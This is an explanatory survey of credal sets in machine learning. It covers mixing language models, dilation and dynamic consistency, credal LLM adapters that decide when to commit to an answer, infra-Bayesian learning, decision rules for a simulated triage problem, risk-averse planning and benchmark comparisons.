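Suppose two models write texts using only the tokens "a" and "b". At every step, model 1 gives "a" a probability of 0.9 and model 2 gives it 0.5. The text "ab" then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under model 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under model 2. Any mixture that uses one model for the whole text gives a probability between 0.09 and 0.25. If the model may change between tokens, the probability can be as high as 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 or as low as 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

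The two ways of mixing differ even with equal weights. Averaging the whole models gives "ab" a probability of 0.17, while averaging the next-token probabilities at each step gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In the average of whole models, a first "a" is evidence for model 1 and raises its weight from 0.50 to 0.64, which makes a following "b" less likely, whereas averaging at each step keeps the weight at 0.50.

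The gap grows with the length of the text, here "ab" repeated.

| Tokens | One model throughout | A new model at each token | Ratio of the upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.0081 to 0.063 | 0.0025 to 0.20 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.00098 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.018 | 19 |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 0.00034 | 357 |

The lower bounds diverge by the same factor. For a text of only a's, both methods give the same bounds, because model 1 gives a the highest probability at every step and model 2 gives it the lowest. Both kinds of bounds are coherent, since each bound is an exact minimum or maximum over a single set of distributions over texts. The first set suits a single unknown source, and the second suits a source that may change at any time.

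### Updating every member

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately and drop any member that assigned the observation zero probability. Suppose the text begins with twenty a's. Model 1 assigned this run a probability about 127,000 times higher than model 2 did, so a Bayesian who started with equal weights would now be almost certain of model 1. But model 2 assigned the run a nonzero probability, so it stays in the set, and the probability of another "a" still ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. Removing members that predicted badly requires an extra rule, such as the threshold on relative likelihood in CreRL.

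Updating can also widen a set, an effect statisticians call *dilation*, and so change which action looks best. Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, give an example with two quantities, X and Y, each of which is 0 or 1. An agent sees X and then guesses Y, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess. The agent knows only that Y is 1 with probability 2/3, so the set contains every joint distribution with that property.

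Before seeing X, the plan with the lowest worst-case expected loss is to guess 1 whatever X is. Its expected loss is 1/3 under every member of the set. If X is 0, some members imply that Y must be 1, and others that Y must be 0. After updating, the probability that Y is 1 can therefore be anything from 0 to 1. Guessing 1 now has a worst-case loss of 1, and the best option is to toss a coin, with an expected loss of 1/2. The same happens if X is 1. The agent therefore knows in advance that it will abandon its plan whatever it sees, and that the new plan has a higher expected loss under every distribution in the original set.

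The problem arises because updating and then taking the worst case separately for each value of X combines two worst cases that cannot both be true. If Y is never 1 when X is 0, it has to be 1 at least two thirds of the time when X is 1, or the overall probability that Y is 1 would fall below 2/3.

*Dynamic consistency* rules out such reversals. It requires that if one plan has a lower worst-case loss than another after every possible observation, it also has a lower one beforehand. In the example, tossing a coin has a lower worst-case loss than guessing 1 after either observation (1/2 against 1), but a higher one beforehand (1/2 against 1/3). Grünwald and Halpern also define *time consistency*, under which a plan is best beforehand exactly when it is best after each observation. Neither condition implies the other in general.

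They explain the reversal with two games against a bookmaker who chooses a distribution from the set. If the bookmaker must choose before X is known, the agent should always guess 1, even after seeing X. If the bookmaker chooses after seeing X, the agent should guess by tossing a coin from the start. They see no real inconsistency as long as the agent knows which game it is playing. An agent that faces a fixed but unknown distribution is in the first game, where updating every distribution in the set and then taking the worst case can give the wrong answer.

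### Rectangular sets and what they cost

A set is *rectangular* if it contains every recombination of its members, meaning that the probabilities of X can come from one member, the probabilities of Y given X = 0 from another, and those given X = 1 from a third. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave the condition its general form, for sequences of any length, in 2003. For a plan δ with loss $L_\delta$, the worst case over a rectangular set 𝒫 splits into separate parts:

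$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_P[L_\delta]\;=\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_x P(X=x)\,\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[L_\delta\mid X=x].$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss after the agent has seen x. Lowering it for one value of x never raises the total, so a plan that is best after every observation is also best beforehand. Grünwald and Halpern prove this, and they prove the reverse for sets whose members all give every observation a positive probability. Rectangularity is sufficient but not necessary, since they also describe a non-rectangular set for which updating never leads the agent to choose a plan that was inferior beforehand.

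Choosing a new model at each token produces a rectangular set, but keeping one model throughout usually does not. Adding all the missing recombinations makes any set rectangular, but it can discard what the agent knew. In the example with X and Y, the enlarged set includes every joint distribution, so the agent no longer knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. It therefore tosses a coin from the start and accepts a loss of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

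*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) shows that deciding after updating is equivalent to taking a worst case over this enlarged set, and gives an example where better data make the result worse. A policy had an effect of either −2 or 2 in a study population, with equal probability. Its effect in the target population is within 1 of that value, and the decision maker believes the target effect is zero on average. A test indicates the right study effect with probability p. Before the test, approving the policy has a worst-case expected loss of 0. If the decision maker updates first, the worst-case losses after the two possible test results average 2p − 1, which is 0.5 for a test that is right three times out of four and 1 for a perfect test.

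This happens because the enlarged set allows the effect to be as low as possible after either test result, which contradicts the belief that the effect averages zero. Lim recommends deciding after updating only if the enlargement adds no new beliefs about the quantity of interest. Here, that would hold if the decision maker had no belief linking the target effects in the two cases.

Despite this drawback, rectangular sets are standard in *robust Markov decision processes*, which describe an agent acting repeatedly in an environment with uncertain dynamics. Each state and action has its own set of distributions over the next state, and the worst case can use a different member each time. A program can therefore calculate the worst case one step at a time, working backwards from the last step, without listing the sequences. In the two-token example, consider the event that the text contains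 exactly one "b". After an "a", the highest probability of a "b" is 0.5, and after a "b", the highest probability of an "a" is 0.9. The worst first step therefore makes "b" as likely as possible, and the total is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. With one model throughout, the upper probability is only 0.50.

### Five adapters on one language model

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use sets in which the same model applies throughout an answer. Their models differ only in a *low-rank adapter*, a small set of trained weights added to a large model whose own weights stay frozen. For each large model and dataset, they train five adapters, which differ in size, learning rate, the layers they modify and the random resample of the training data. The lower and upper probabilities of an answer are the lowest and highest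 probabilities the five adapters give it.

The system decides between answers by *interval dominance*. It keeps answer a if

$$\overline{P}(a)\ \ge\ \max_b\ \underline{P}(b),$$

and *commits* to an answer if it is the only one left. Otherwise it presents all the answers it has kept. With the three image classifiers from the earlier example, the lower probability of A is 0.5 and the upper probabilities of B and C are 0.4 and 0.3, so the rule commits to A. It uses only the bounds on single answers and therefore gives the same result for the hull and the box. It is also the most cautious of the standard decision rules, because it can keep an answer that every adapter ranks below another.

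For multiple-choice questions, the program applies the rule to the first token, which is the letter of an option. Open-ended answers need a search:

1. Extend each partial answer by one token and record the probability of the result under each adapter.
2. Drop a partial answer if even its highest probability is below the lower probability of some completed answer.
3. Keep at most eight partial answers, and stop after 32 tokens.
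4. Group completed answers that all five adapters judge to mean the same.

Applying dominance to each next token would be simpler, but it can lose the best answer. For example, one first token may have a probability of 0.5 split evenly over ten answers, while another has a probability of 0.3 and leads to a single answer. The second token starts the most probable answer, but dominance could drop it because the first token is more probable. On 500 development questions, with Llama as the frozen model, the program committed to an answer on 40.8 per cent when it dropped whole partial answers and on 35.0 per cent when it dropped single tokens, with almost the same accuracy.

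The search leaves many answers unwritten. Let $P_m(c)$ be the probability that adapter m gives to the answers found with meaning c, and $u_m$ the probability it gives to everything the search did not write out. The bounds on a meaning are

$$\underline{P}(c)=\min_m P_m(c),\qquad \overline{P}(c)=\max_m\big[P_m(c)+u_m\big].$$

The upper bound is calculated as if all the unwritten answers had meaning c. The program commits only if the lower bound of the chosen meaning is also at least the largest $u_m$.

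One test passage describes the festival of Diwali, and the question is what families make for it. The adapters gave the first token "special" probabilities from 0.029 to 0.938, mainly because some gave more probability to "Special" with a capital letter. The rule left four possible first tokens, so the program could not commit on the first token. The search found five answers, including the correct "special holiday meals", and all the adapters classified them as equivalent. Their combined probability was between 0.776 and 0.872, and the largest unwritten probability was 0.224, so the program committed with a lower probability of 0.776.

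### How often the system commits

Manchingal and colleagues tested three open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. CoQA has questions about a passage, and TriviaQA has factual questions with or without a passage. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the system committed to an answer, followed by its accuracy on those questions. Each entry is based on 250 questions.

| Test | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
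|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.6 / 96 | 40.4 / 95 | 30.8 / 91 |
| CoQA, wrong passage | 3.6 / 33 | 3.6 / 22 | 7.6 / 32 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 45.6 / 96 | 32.0 / 96 | 24.4 / 95 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 1.2 / 100 | 1.2 / 100 | 6.4 / 94 |

If the system always had to give its best answer, its accuracy on CoQA would be 74 to 78 per cent, so it commits mostly on questions it can answer. When given a wrong passage, it commits far less often, but most of the answers it still commits to are wrong. On TriviaQA with a passage, it hardly ever commits, because one adapter writes answers in lower case and the others capitalise them. The search then misses about 80 per cent of the probability. The perfect accuracy of Gemma and Llama in that row is calculated from only three questions each.

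On two multiple-choice datasets, the system committed to an answer on 73 to 91 per cent of questions, with an accuracy of 90 to 98 per cent. Manchingal and colleagues also grouped the questions by confidence and compared each group's accuracy with its average interval. The accuracy lay inside the interval in 24 of 30 groups. In the other six it was below the lower bound, so the adapters were jointly overconfident. All five adapters share one frozen model, so they can agree and still be wrong because of an error in that model.

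The closest comparison is with the average of the same five adapters. When each method answered the 80 per cent of CoQA questions it was most confident about, the credal system led by 3.5 points on Qwen and by half a point, or one question out of 200, on Gemma and Llama. On TriviaQA with a passage, the average led on all three models, by up to 4.5 points. The lower bound was much better than the average at detecting wrong TriviaQA passages on Gemma, with an AUROC of 88.2 per cent against 72.3, but the average was better on Qwen.

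The argument for using the set therefore depends more on the decision to commit to an answer than on ranking the answers. Manchingal and colleagues stress that this decision needs no tuned threshold. In practice, the rule is nearly the same as a fixed threshold of 0.5, and the two disagreed on nine of 2,250 test questions. If the lower probability of a meaning is above 0.5, every adapter assigns less than half the probability to all other meanings combined, so the rule always commits.

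Commitment also does not indicate whether a request should be answered. With Gemma, the system committed on 97 per cent of harmful requests and 38 per cent of harmless ones. The committed answers to harmful requests were refusals, on which all the adapters agreed because of safety training.

### Answers on the list and off it

For a fixed list of answers plus one entry for "anything else", each adapter gives one distribution, so the lowest and highest probabilities over the adapters are coherent, as they were for several networks and one image. The widened upper bounds are coherent too. Each way of dividing an adapter's unwritten probability among the listed meanings and "anything else" gives a distribution. Over all these distributions from all the adapters, the highest probability of a meaning $c$ is $\max_m[P_m(c)+u_m]$, and the lowest is $\min_m P_m(c)$.

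For a meaning not on the list, the program gives only the bounds 0 and the largest $u_m$ on its probability. In the Diwali example, every unlisted answer, even an absurd one, has bounds of 0 and 0.224. An adapter could score any particular answer exactly, but someone would first have to propose it.

Leaving out the probability of answers not on the list treats the list as complete. When Manchingal and colleagues left it out on CoQA, commitment with Llama rose from 40.4 to 66.0 per cent of questions and accuracy fell from 95 to 90 per cent. The list also depends on the adapters. If the list is fixed, adding an adapter can only widen the intervals and make commitment rarer. But with Gemma, adding a third adapter raised commitment from 44.8 to 53.8 per cent, because the search then found and grouped different answers.

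This coherence covers only the answers to a single prompt. A language model can assign a high probability to "yes" both when asked whether a statement is true and when asked whether it is false. The bounds for each prompt are then coherent, even though the two answers contradict each other.

### Variety in stories

The questions in these tests have one correct answer, but a story can continue in many good ways. In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) asked whether language models vary their stories as much as people do. They took 500 writing prompts with ten human stories each and generated 100,000 stories with four models and five ways of sampling tokens. For people and for each combination of model and sampling method, they measured how much the ten stories for each prompt differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. This gave each of them 500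 points, one per prompt, and the hull of those points formed its set.

These hulls are called credal sets, but their points are scores for variety, not probability distributions, so the hulls have no lower or upper expectations and the theory of coherence does not apply to them. A few unusual prompts can also determine the shape of a whole hull.

Gemma-2B at a low sampling temperature matched people best, scoring 0.434 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is unclear what this score means, because the paper defines calibration as the overlap between two hulls but lists an overlap of only 0.033 for the same model. The match is poor by either number. The two models without instruction training had hulls about half the volume of the human one, while those of the two instruction-tuned models were 1.7 times as large. All four models are small and now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

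Garces Arias and colleagues attribute 39 to 72 per cent of the variation to the choice of sampling method and count that part as epistemic uncertainty. But the user chooses the sampling method, so this part measures sensitivity to a setting more than lack of knowledge.

### Learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

Any model of a complicated environment is wrong in some respect, including each of a language model's adapters. Bayesian theories of learning usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is the true environment. *Infra-Bayesian* learning theory, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for research on AI alignment, drops this assumption. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of environments, and it is correct if the set contains the true environment. A hypothesis can therefore describe some regularities and leave the rest unspecified.

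A *policy* π tells the agent what to do after every possible history of actions and observations. In the simplest version of the theory, a hypothesis Λ assigns to each policy a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over infinite histories. The agent judges a policy by its worst-case expected loss over this set. Its *regret* is the difference from the best achievable worst case:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi,\Lambda)=\max_{P\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_P[L]\;-\;\min_{\pi'}\max_{P\in\Lambda(\pi')}\mathbb{E}_P[L].$$

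The agent compares whole policies from the start, so dynamic consistency does not require the set to be rectangular.

The loss L discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so early mistakes matter less as γ approaches 1. A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret tends to zero as γ approaches 1 under every hypothesis in the class. The same policies have to work for every hypothesis because the agent does not know which one is correct.

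For example, suppose an agent pulls one of two levers every day. Under the first hypothesis, lever 1 has an expected daily loss of at most 0.3, and lever 2's losses are unconstrained. The second hypothesis swaps the two levers. The best worst-case loss is 0.3 per day under either hypothesis. The agent can pull lever 1 until its average loss is clearly above 0.3 and then switch to lever 2 for good. If the first hypothesis is correct, the agent almost never switches, and if the second is correct, the agent stays with lever 1 only while its average loss is near or below 0.3. The regret tends to zero in both cases, so the class is learnable, even though each hypothesis leaves one lever's losses unconstrained.

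The agent can also put a prior on the hypotheses and choose the policy with the lowest average worst-case loss under that prior. If a countable class of hypotheses is learnable and the prior gives every hypothesis in it a positive probability, policies chosen this way learn the class. The theory also allows a set of priors instead of a single one, which leaves the probabilities of the hypotheses themselves imprecise.

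These results show that suitable policies exist, but they don't show how to train a neural network to follow one. An engineer would still need hypotheses that a program can represent, a way to compute the worst case over each set of histories, and a way to search the possible policies. With neural networks, the worst-case computation and the search would again be approximate, but the guarantees assume that both are exact.

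## Decisions and measured performance

If a model outputs a single distribution, a user can pick the action with the lowest expected loss. With a set of distributions, each action has a range of expected losses. These ranges often overlap, so the user needs a further rule to choose an action.

### One patient, three rules

In a simulated triage problem from Löhr and colleagues, a doctor can send a patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The table gives the paper's cost for each action under each condition. The last two columns, added here, show each action's expected cost under two invented forecasts. Network 1 gives healthy, flu and sepsis probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and network 2 gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

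| Action | Healthy | Flu | Sepsis | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 4 | 20 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Treat for flu | 6 | 1 | 14 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Intensive care | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

The credal set here contains both forecasts and all their mixtures. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, also called *Γ-maximin*, picks the action whose highest expected loss over the set is lowest. The doctor therefore treats the patient for flu, which has a highest expected loss of 5.9, compared with 8.0 and 6.6 for the other two actions.

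Levi's *E-admissibility* allows any action that has the lowest expected cost under at least one member of the set. Sending the patient home has the lowest expected cost under network 1, and intensive care has the lowest under network 2. Flu treatment never does. At the equal mixture its expected cost is 5.85, while the other two actions are both at 5.40, and at any other mixture one of those two is below 5.40. Flu treatment, which the best-worst-case rule picks, is therefore the only action that is not E-admissible.

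Walley's *maximality* rejects an action only if a single alternative has a lower expected cost under every member of the set. It keeps all three actions, because sending the patient home has a higher expected cost than flu treatment under network 2, and intensive care has a higher one under network 1. Interval dominance, the rule from the language-model tests, rejects even fewer actions. If a more expensive flu medicine added 0.05 to every cost, maximality would reject it, but interval dominance would keep it because its expected cost range of 5.85 to 5.95 overlaps that of the cheaper medicine.

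Flu treatment is still a defensible compromise because its expected cost is at most 3.0 above that of the best action, compared with 3.8 for either of the other actions. Maximality and E-admissibility can leave several actions, so someone still has to choose. Simeone suggests treating abstention, such as handing the case to a person, as another action with its own cost. Suppose a blood test costs 3 and settles the diagnosis, letting the doctor choose the cheapest action. Testing then has an expected cost of 3.4 under network 1 and 4.1 under network 2. Under the best-worst-case rule, the doctor now orders the test, while the other two rules leave only the test and sending the patient home.

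The shape of the set also affects the decision. If the box replaces the hull, the set includes (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which raises the worst-case expected loss of flu treatment to 7.4. Without the blood test, intensive care then has the lowest worst-case expected loss, at 6.6. The box also includes (0.35, 0.5, 0.15), under which flu treatment has the lowest expected loss, so flu treatment becomes E-admissible.

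### Rare disasters with a known probability

All these rules compare expected losses, so they can select an action that risks a rare disaster of known probability. If network 1 is exactly right, sending everyone home has the lowest expected loss, even though one patient in ten has sepsis and incurs a loss of 20.

Simeone considers a user who wants the lowest loss that an action can guarantee with a chosen probability. This user can work with a set of outcomes instead of a set of distributions. Under network 1, the set {healthy, flu} is large enough for a 90 per cent guarantee, and sending the patient home then gives a loss of at most 4. A 95 per cent guarantee has to include sepsis, and the best choice is then intensive care, with a loss of at most 8. Simeone proves that choosing the action with the best worst case over a suitable set of outcomes gives as good a guarantee as optimising the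 guarantee directly. However, the guarantee does not account for how bad the outcomes outside the set are.

Löhr and colleagues use CVaR, which averages those cases, and combine it with a credal set. If c(y, a) is the cost of action a under condition y, their rule solves

$$\min_a\ \max_{q\in\mathcal{C}(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\max(c(y,a)-v,\,0)\big].$$

The rule counts only the part of a decision's loss above the threshold v. With v = 6 and the original hull, the highest expected excess is 4.2 for sending the patient home, 2.4 for flu treatment and 1.4 for intensive care, so the rule now picks intensive care. To choose v, the program makes all the decisions on held-out data with each of a range of values and keeps the value that gives the lowest result in the earlier threshold formula for CVaR.

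The level δ sets how much weight the rule gives the worst outcomes, and the relative-likelihood threshold α separately sets the size of the credal set. At δ = 1, the rule minimizes the worst-case expected cost over the credal set. At α = 1, the set shrinks to a single estimate, and the rule guards only against bad outcomes under that estimate.

### Driving, triage and tissue images

The simplest test is a drive across a grid. The short road takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, so 27 per cent of drives along it crash. Its expected reward is 20.4. A 26-step detour has no risk of a crash and a reward of 14. The agent plans from past data in which each hazard cell appears k times, with k between 1 and 50. If the data contain no crash in a cell, the best estimate of its crash probability is zero, but the credal set includes probabilities up to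 $1-0.15^{1/k}$. This upper limit is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

An agent that applied the CVaR rule to the best estimates took the short road while it had too few observations to notice the danger. An agent that applied the same rule to the credal sets did not crash at any k. Both agents used the same data, so the difference comes from the credal sets. The result also depends on 1,000 observations of every safe cell, which keep the upper probability of a crash on the detour at 4.6 per cent. With 50 observations per cell, that upper probability would be 61 per cent, and the detour would look dangerous too.

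The triage test used simulated patients, a fifth of whom had sepsis. A quarter of the septic patients looked almost healthy, and another 15 per cent had unusual symptoms. The training data contained only about six of these unusual cases, so almost all the training patients with those symptoms were healthy. An ordinary network that minimised expected cost had a CVaR of 10.2 and an average cost of 1.63. The new rule, with credal sets from local evidence, had a CVaR of 6.7 and an average cost of 1.97. Admitting everyone to intensive care gives a CVaR of 8 and an average cost of about 5.8.

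Applying the rule to the ordinary network's forecasts, or to sets from the credal wrapper, also lowered the CVaR. But nearly every patient then went to intensive care, and the average cost was about three times as high. The advantage of local evidence depended on data being scarce. With 30 unusual septic cases in training, the CVaR was 6.36 for the wrapper's sets, 6.49 for local evidence and 7.4 for the ordinary network.

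This comparison isolates the effect of the set less well than the driving test does, because the forecasts differed as well as the sets. The local-evidence method measured distances between patients' data directly, while the other methods used trained networks. A better control keeps the local estimate and removes only the set, by fixing α at 1.

Löhr and colleagues ran that control on PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of tissue. On undamaged images, α = 1 gave the lowest average loss but a higher CVaR than larger sets did. Its losses rose increasingly as the images became more damaged. An α near zero pushed every forecast towards equal probabilities. This gave a low CVaR but a high average loss, so a low CVaR alone is weak evidence for a method.

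On the same images, the full method's CVaR was no higher than that of SQwash or AdaCVaR, two methods that concentrate training on the highest losses. Its average loss was slightly higher on lightly damaged images and lower on badly damaged ones. These results use the logarithmic loss, which can be extremely large for a single overconfident error. The gaps were smaller with the Brier loss, a squared error that never exceeds 2.

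### Checking a controller before use

An ensemble's lowest and highest predictions can also help to check a controller that someone has already trained. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, looked for a lower bound on a simulated robot's performance when the distribution of its starting states is unknown. Their procedure has four steps:

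1. Simulate the robot from 200 starting states and record its average reward in each run.
2. Train three small networks to predict the reward from the starting state, and take the lowest and highest predictions as an interval.
3. Find the state with the widest interval, simulate 200 more runs near it and retrain the networks. Repeat this 20 times.
4. Find the lowest prediction over the explored region and subtract a safety margin.

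In steps 3 and 4, a verification program called Sherlock searches whole regions of starting states. A theorem then shows that the chance of the reward falling outside the widened interval is at most 1/λ, where λ also sets the size of the margin. With λ = 20, the reward falls inside the interval with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The theorem assumes that the true distribution over starting states belongs to a family made by contaminating a mixture of uniform distributions over the explored regions.

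On ten robot tasks, more than 99 per cent of 20,000 randomly drawn starts gave a reward above the bound. Dutta and colleagues also compared their intervals with conformal prediction on starts drawn from a different distribution from the one used in training. Their intervals covered 99 to 100 per cent of the rewards, and the conformal intervals covered 91 to 100 per cent, against a target of 95 per cent.

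However, the test provides little evidence about shift, because conformal coverage averaged about 95 per cent over the ten tasks both with and without the change in distribution. The networks' intervals were also wider than the conformal ones on eight of the ten tasks. For balancing a pendulum, their average width was 0.042, compared with 0.0012 for conformal prediction. The safety margin accounts for 0.04 of the 0.042, so the high coverage on that task comes mainly from the chosen margin and very little from disagreement between the networks.

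### A common benchmark

The benchmark in *probly* runs the same tests on many methods, including credal methods, ordinary and Bayesian ensembles, and calibration methods, which correct a single network's probabilities. In the *selective prediction* test, a program leaves the most uncertain images unlabeled. Its score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all possible proportions of unlabeled images. This test used ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with three runs per method.

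A single ordinary network was highly competitive. Some of the methods that beat it used credal sets, and others used distributions over forecasts, as Bayesian methods do. *probly* concludes that the way a method builds its ensemble matters more here than the way it represents uncertainty. Evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over forecasts directly, consistently did worse than the ordinary network.

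One likely reason representation matters so little is that the test ranks images by total uncertainty, which for a credal set is usually measured by the highest entropy in the set. In the earlier image example, the highest entropy over the hull of the three networks' forecasts is 1.44 bits, and the entropy of their averaged forecast is 1.36 bits. Rankings based on two quantities this similar will often agree.

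The second test used the same type of network to separate ImageNet photographs from outside images, this time by epistemic uncertainty. On outside images that differ plainly from ImageNet (textures and iNaturalist's plants and animals), CreRL, the deep ensemble and several other methods clearly beat the single network. Credal methods and distributions over forecasts again ranked highest, and evidential methods were again among the worst.

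In *active learning*, the model chooses which examples people should label next. The benchmark used two tabular datasets, starting with 1,000 labelled examples and adding 1,000 in each of ten rounds. No method beat an ordinary network that used *margin sampling*, which picks the examples whose two most likely labels are closest in probability. Most methods also failed to beat an ordinary network that picked examples at random. The calibration methods did best, although they don't represent epistemic uncertainty.

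On these datasets, choosing which examples to label by their total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them by their epistemic uncertainty. This is surprising, because labels should help most where the model lacks knowledge. The paper suggests that randomness in the labels is highest near the boundary between classes, where a new label is especially useful. It also notes that a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty could produce the same result, even if choosing by epistemic uncertainty is sound in principle.

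On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks, the deep ensemble, credal ensembling and the credal wrapper clearly beat an ordinary network that used margin sampling. These ensembles matched that network even when they picked examples at random, so most of their advantage came from more accurate predictions rather than a better choice of examples. Two single-network methods came close to the ensembles.

*probly* shares several authors with CreRL and decalibration, and its team wrote the library's versions of the competing methods. The benchmark is therefore not fully independent, although the active-learning results do not favour the team's own methods. The library does not include CreDRO, so the benchmark does not test it.

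### Why single papers report larger gains

CreDRO beat the credal wrapper in the CreDRO paper's tests, but the two were almost level in the later comparison by Löhr and colleagues. CreDRO's score on house numbers hardly changed between the two comparisons, while the wrapper's rose from 95.7 to 97.1 with half as many networks. A smaller ensemble cannot explain a higher score, so the wrapper's networks must have differed in some other way, probably in how they were trained, and training a baseline better can erase a small gain over it.

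The choice of uncertainty measure can affect a comparison as much as the choice of method. Most credal papers use the entropy range, which is the highest minus the lowest entropy in the set. González-García and colleagues object that this difference has no clear meaning of its own because it is only the remainder of a subtraction. The entropy range also depends on where the set lies. With two labels, the probability intervals from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1 both have a width of 0.2, but their entropy ranges are 0.03 and 0.72 bits.

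Löhr and colleagues scored the same sets with both measures. The table shows AUROC in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers (SVHN) and handwritten digits (MNIST) as out-of-distribution images.

| Method | SVHN, entropy range | SVHN, width | MNIST, entropy range | MNIST, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | 97.1 | 95.5 | 96.1 | 94.6 |
| CreDRO | 97.2 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 94.9 |
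| Decalibration | 91.1 | 94.2 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Local evidence | 98.0 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 97.6 |

The credal wrapper uses an ensemble of ten networks, while decalibration needs only one. On handwritten digits, the credal wrapper outperforms decalibration by 5.6 points with the entropy range but by only 0.1 points with the average width. A paper that reported only the entropy range would make the credal wrapper look far better than decalibration.

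Results also change with the dataset. When Löhr and colleagues trained networks on images of blood cells, the credal wrapper had an AUROC of 6.7 per cent for detecting retina images and 2.5 per cent for breast images. Guessing scores 50 per cent, so the wrapper was almost always more uncertain about the blood cells than about the other images. Local evidence scored 99.5 and 98.3 per cent. Results on small photographs such as those in CIFAR-10 are therefore a poor guide to how a method will rank on medical images.

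### The set or the extra networks

A credal ensemble uses several networks and turns their forecasts into a set, so comparing it with a single ordinary network measures the combined effect of both changes. To test the set alone, an engineer can train one ensemble and measure its uncertainty with and without the set. If the averaged forecast supplies the label in both cases, accuracy is identical, and any difference in selective prediction or detection comes from the set. The CreDRO experiments include such a comparison for detection, where the set added 0.9 to 2.4 points.

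In active learning, the same ensemble can choose examples to label at random, by margin sampling on its averaged prediction, or by a measure computed from its credal set. *probly* reports CIFAR-10 results for all three. The ensembles had most of their advantage over a single network even when they chose examples at random, and margin sampling, which ignores the credal set, worked best. The extra networks helped in these results, but there is no sign that the credal set added anything.

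The extra networks also multiply the computation needed for training, so their effect needs a separate control. An engineer could compare the ensemble with one larger network trained with the same computation, or with a method that builds a set from a single network. One such method, local evidence, trains about ten times faster than the ensembles and had the best detection scores in its developers' tests. A useful set therefore does not require several networks, though no other group has yet confirmed the result in these comparisons.

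The appropriate test for decisions gives two agents the same forecasts and losses but lets only one use the set. The driving experiment used this test, and the set prevented crashes when data about the hazard were scarce. Selective prediction and detection would not have measured that benefit, because they only rank inputs by uncertainty and don't account for the harm a wrong action would cause.
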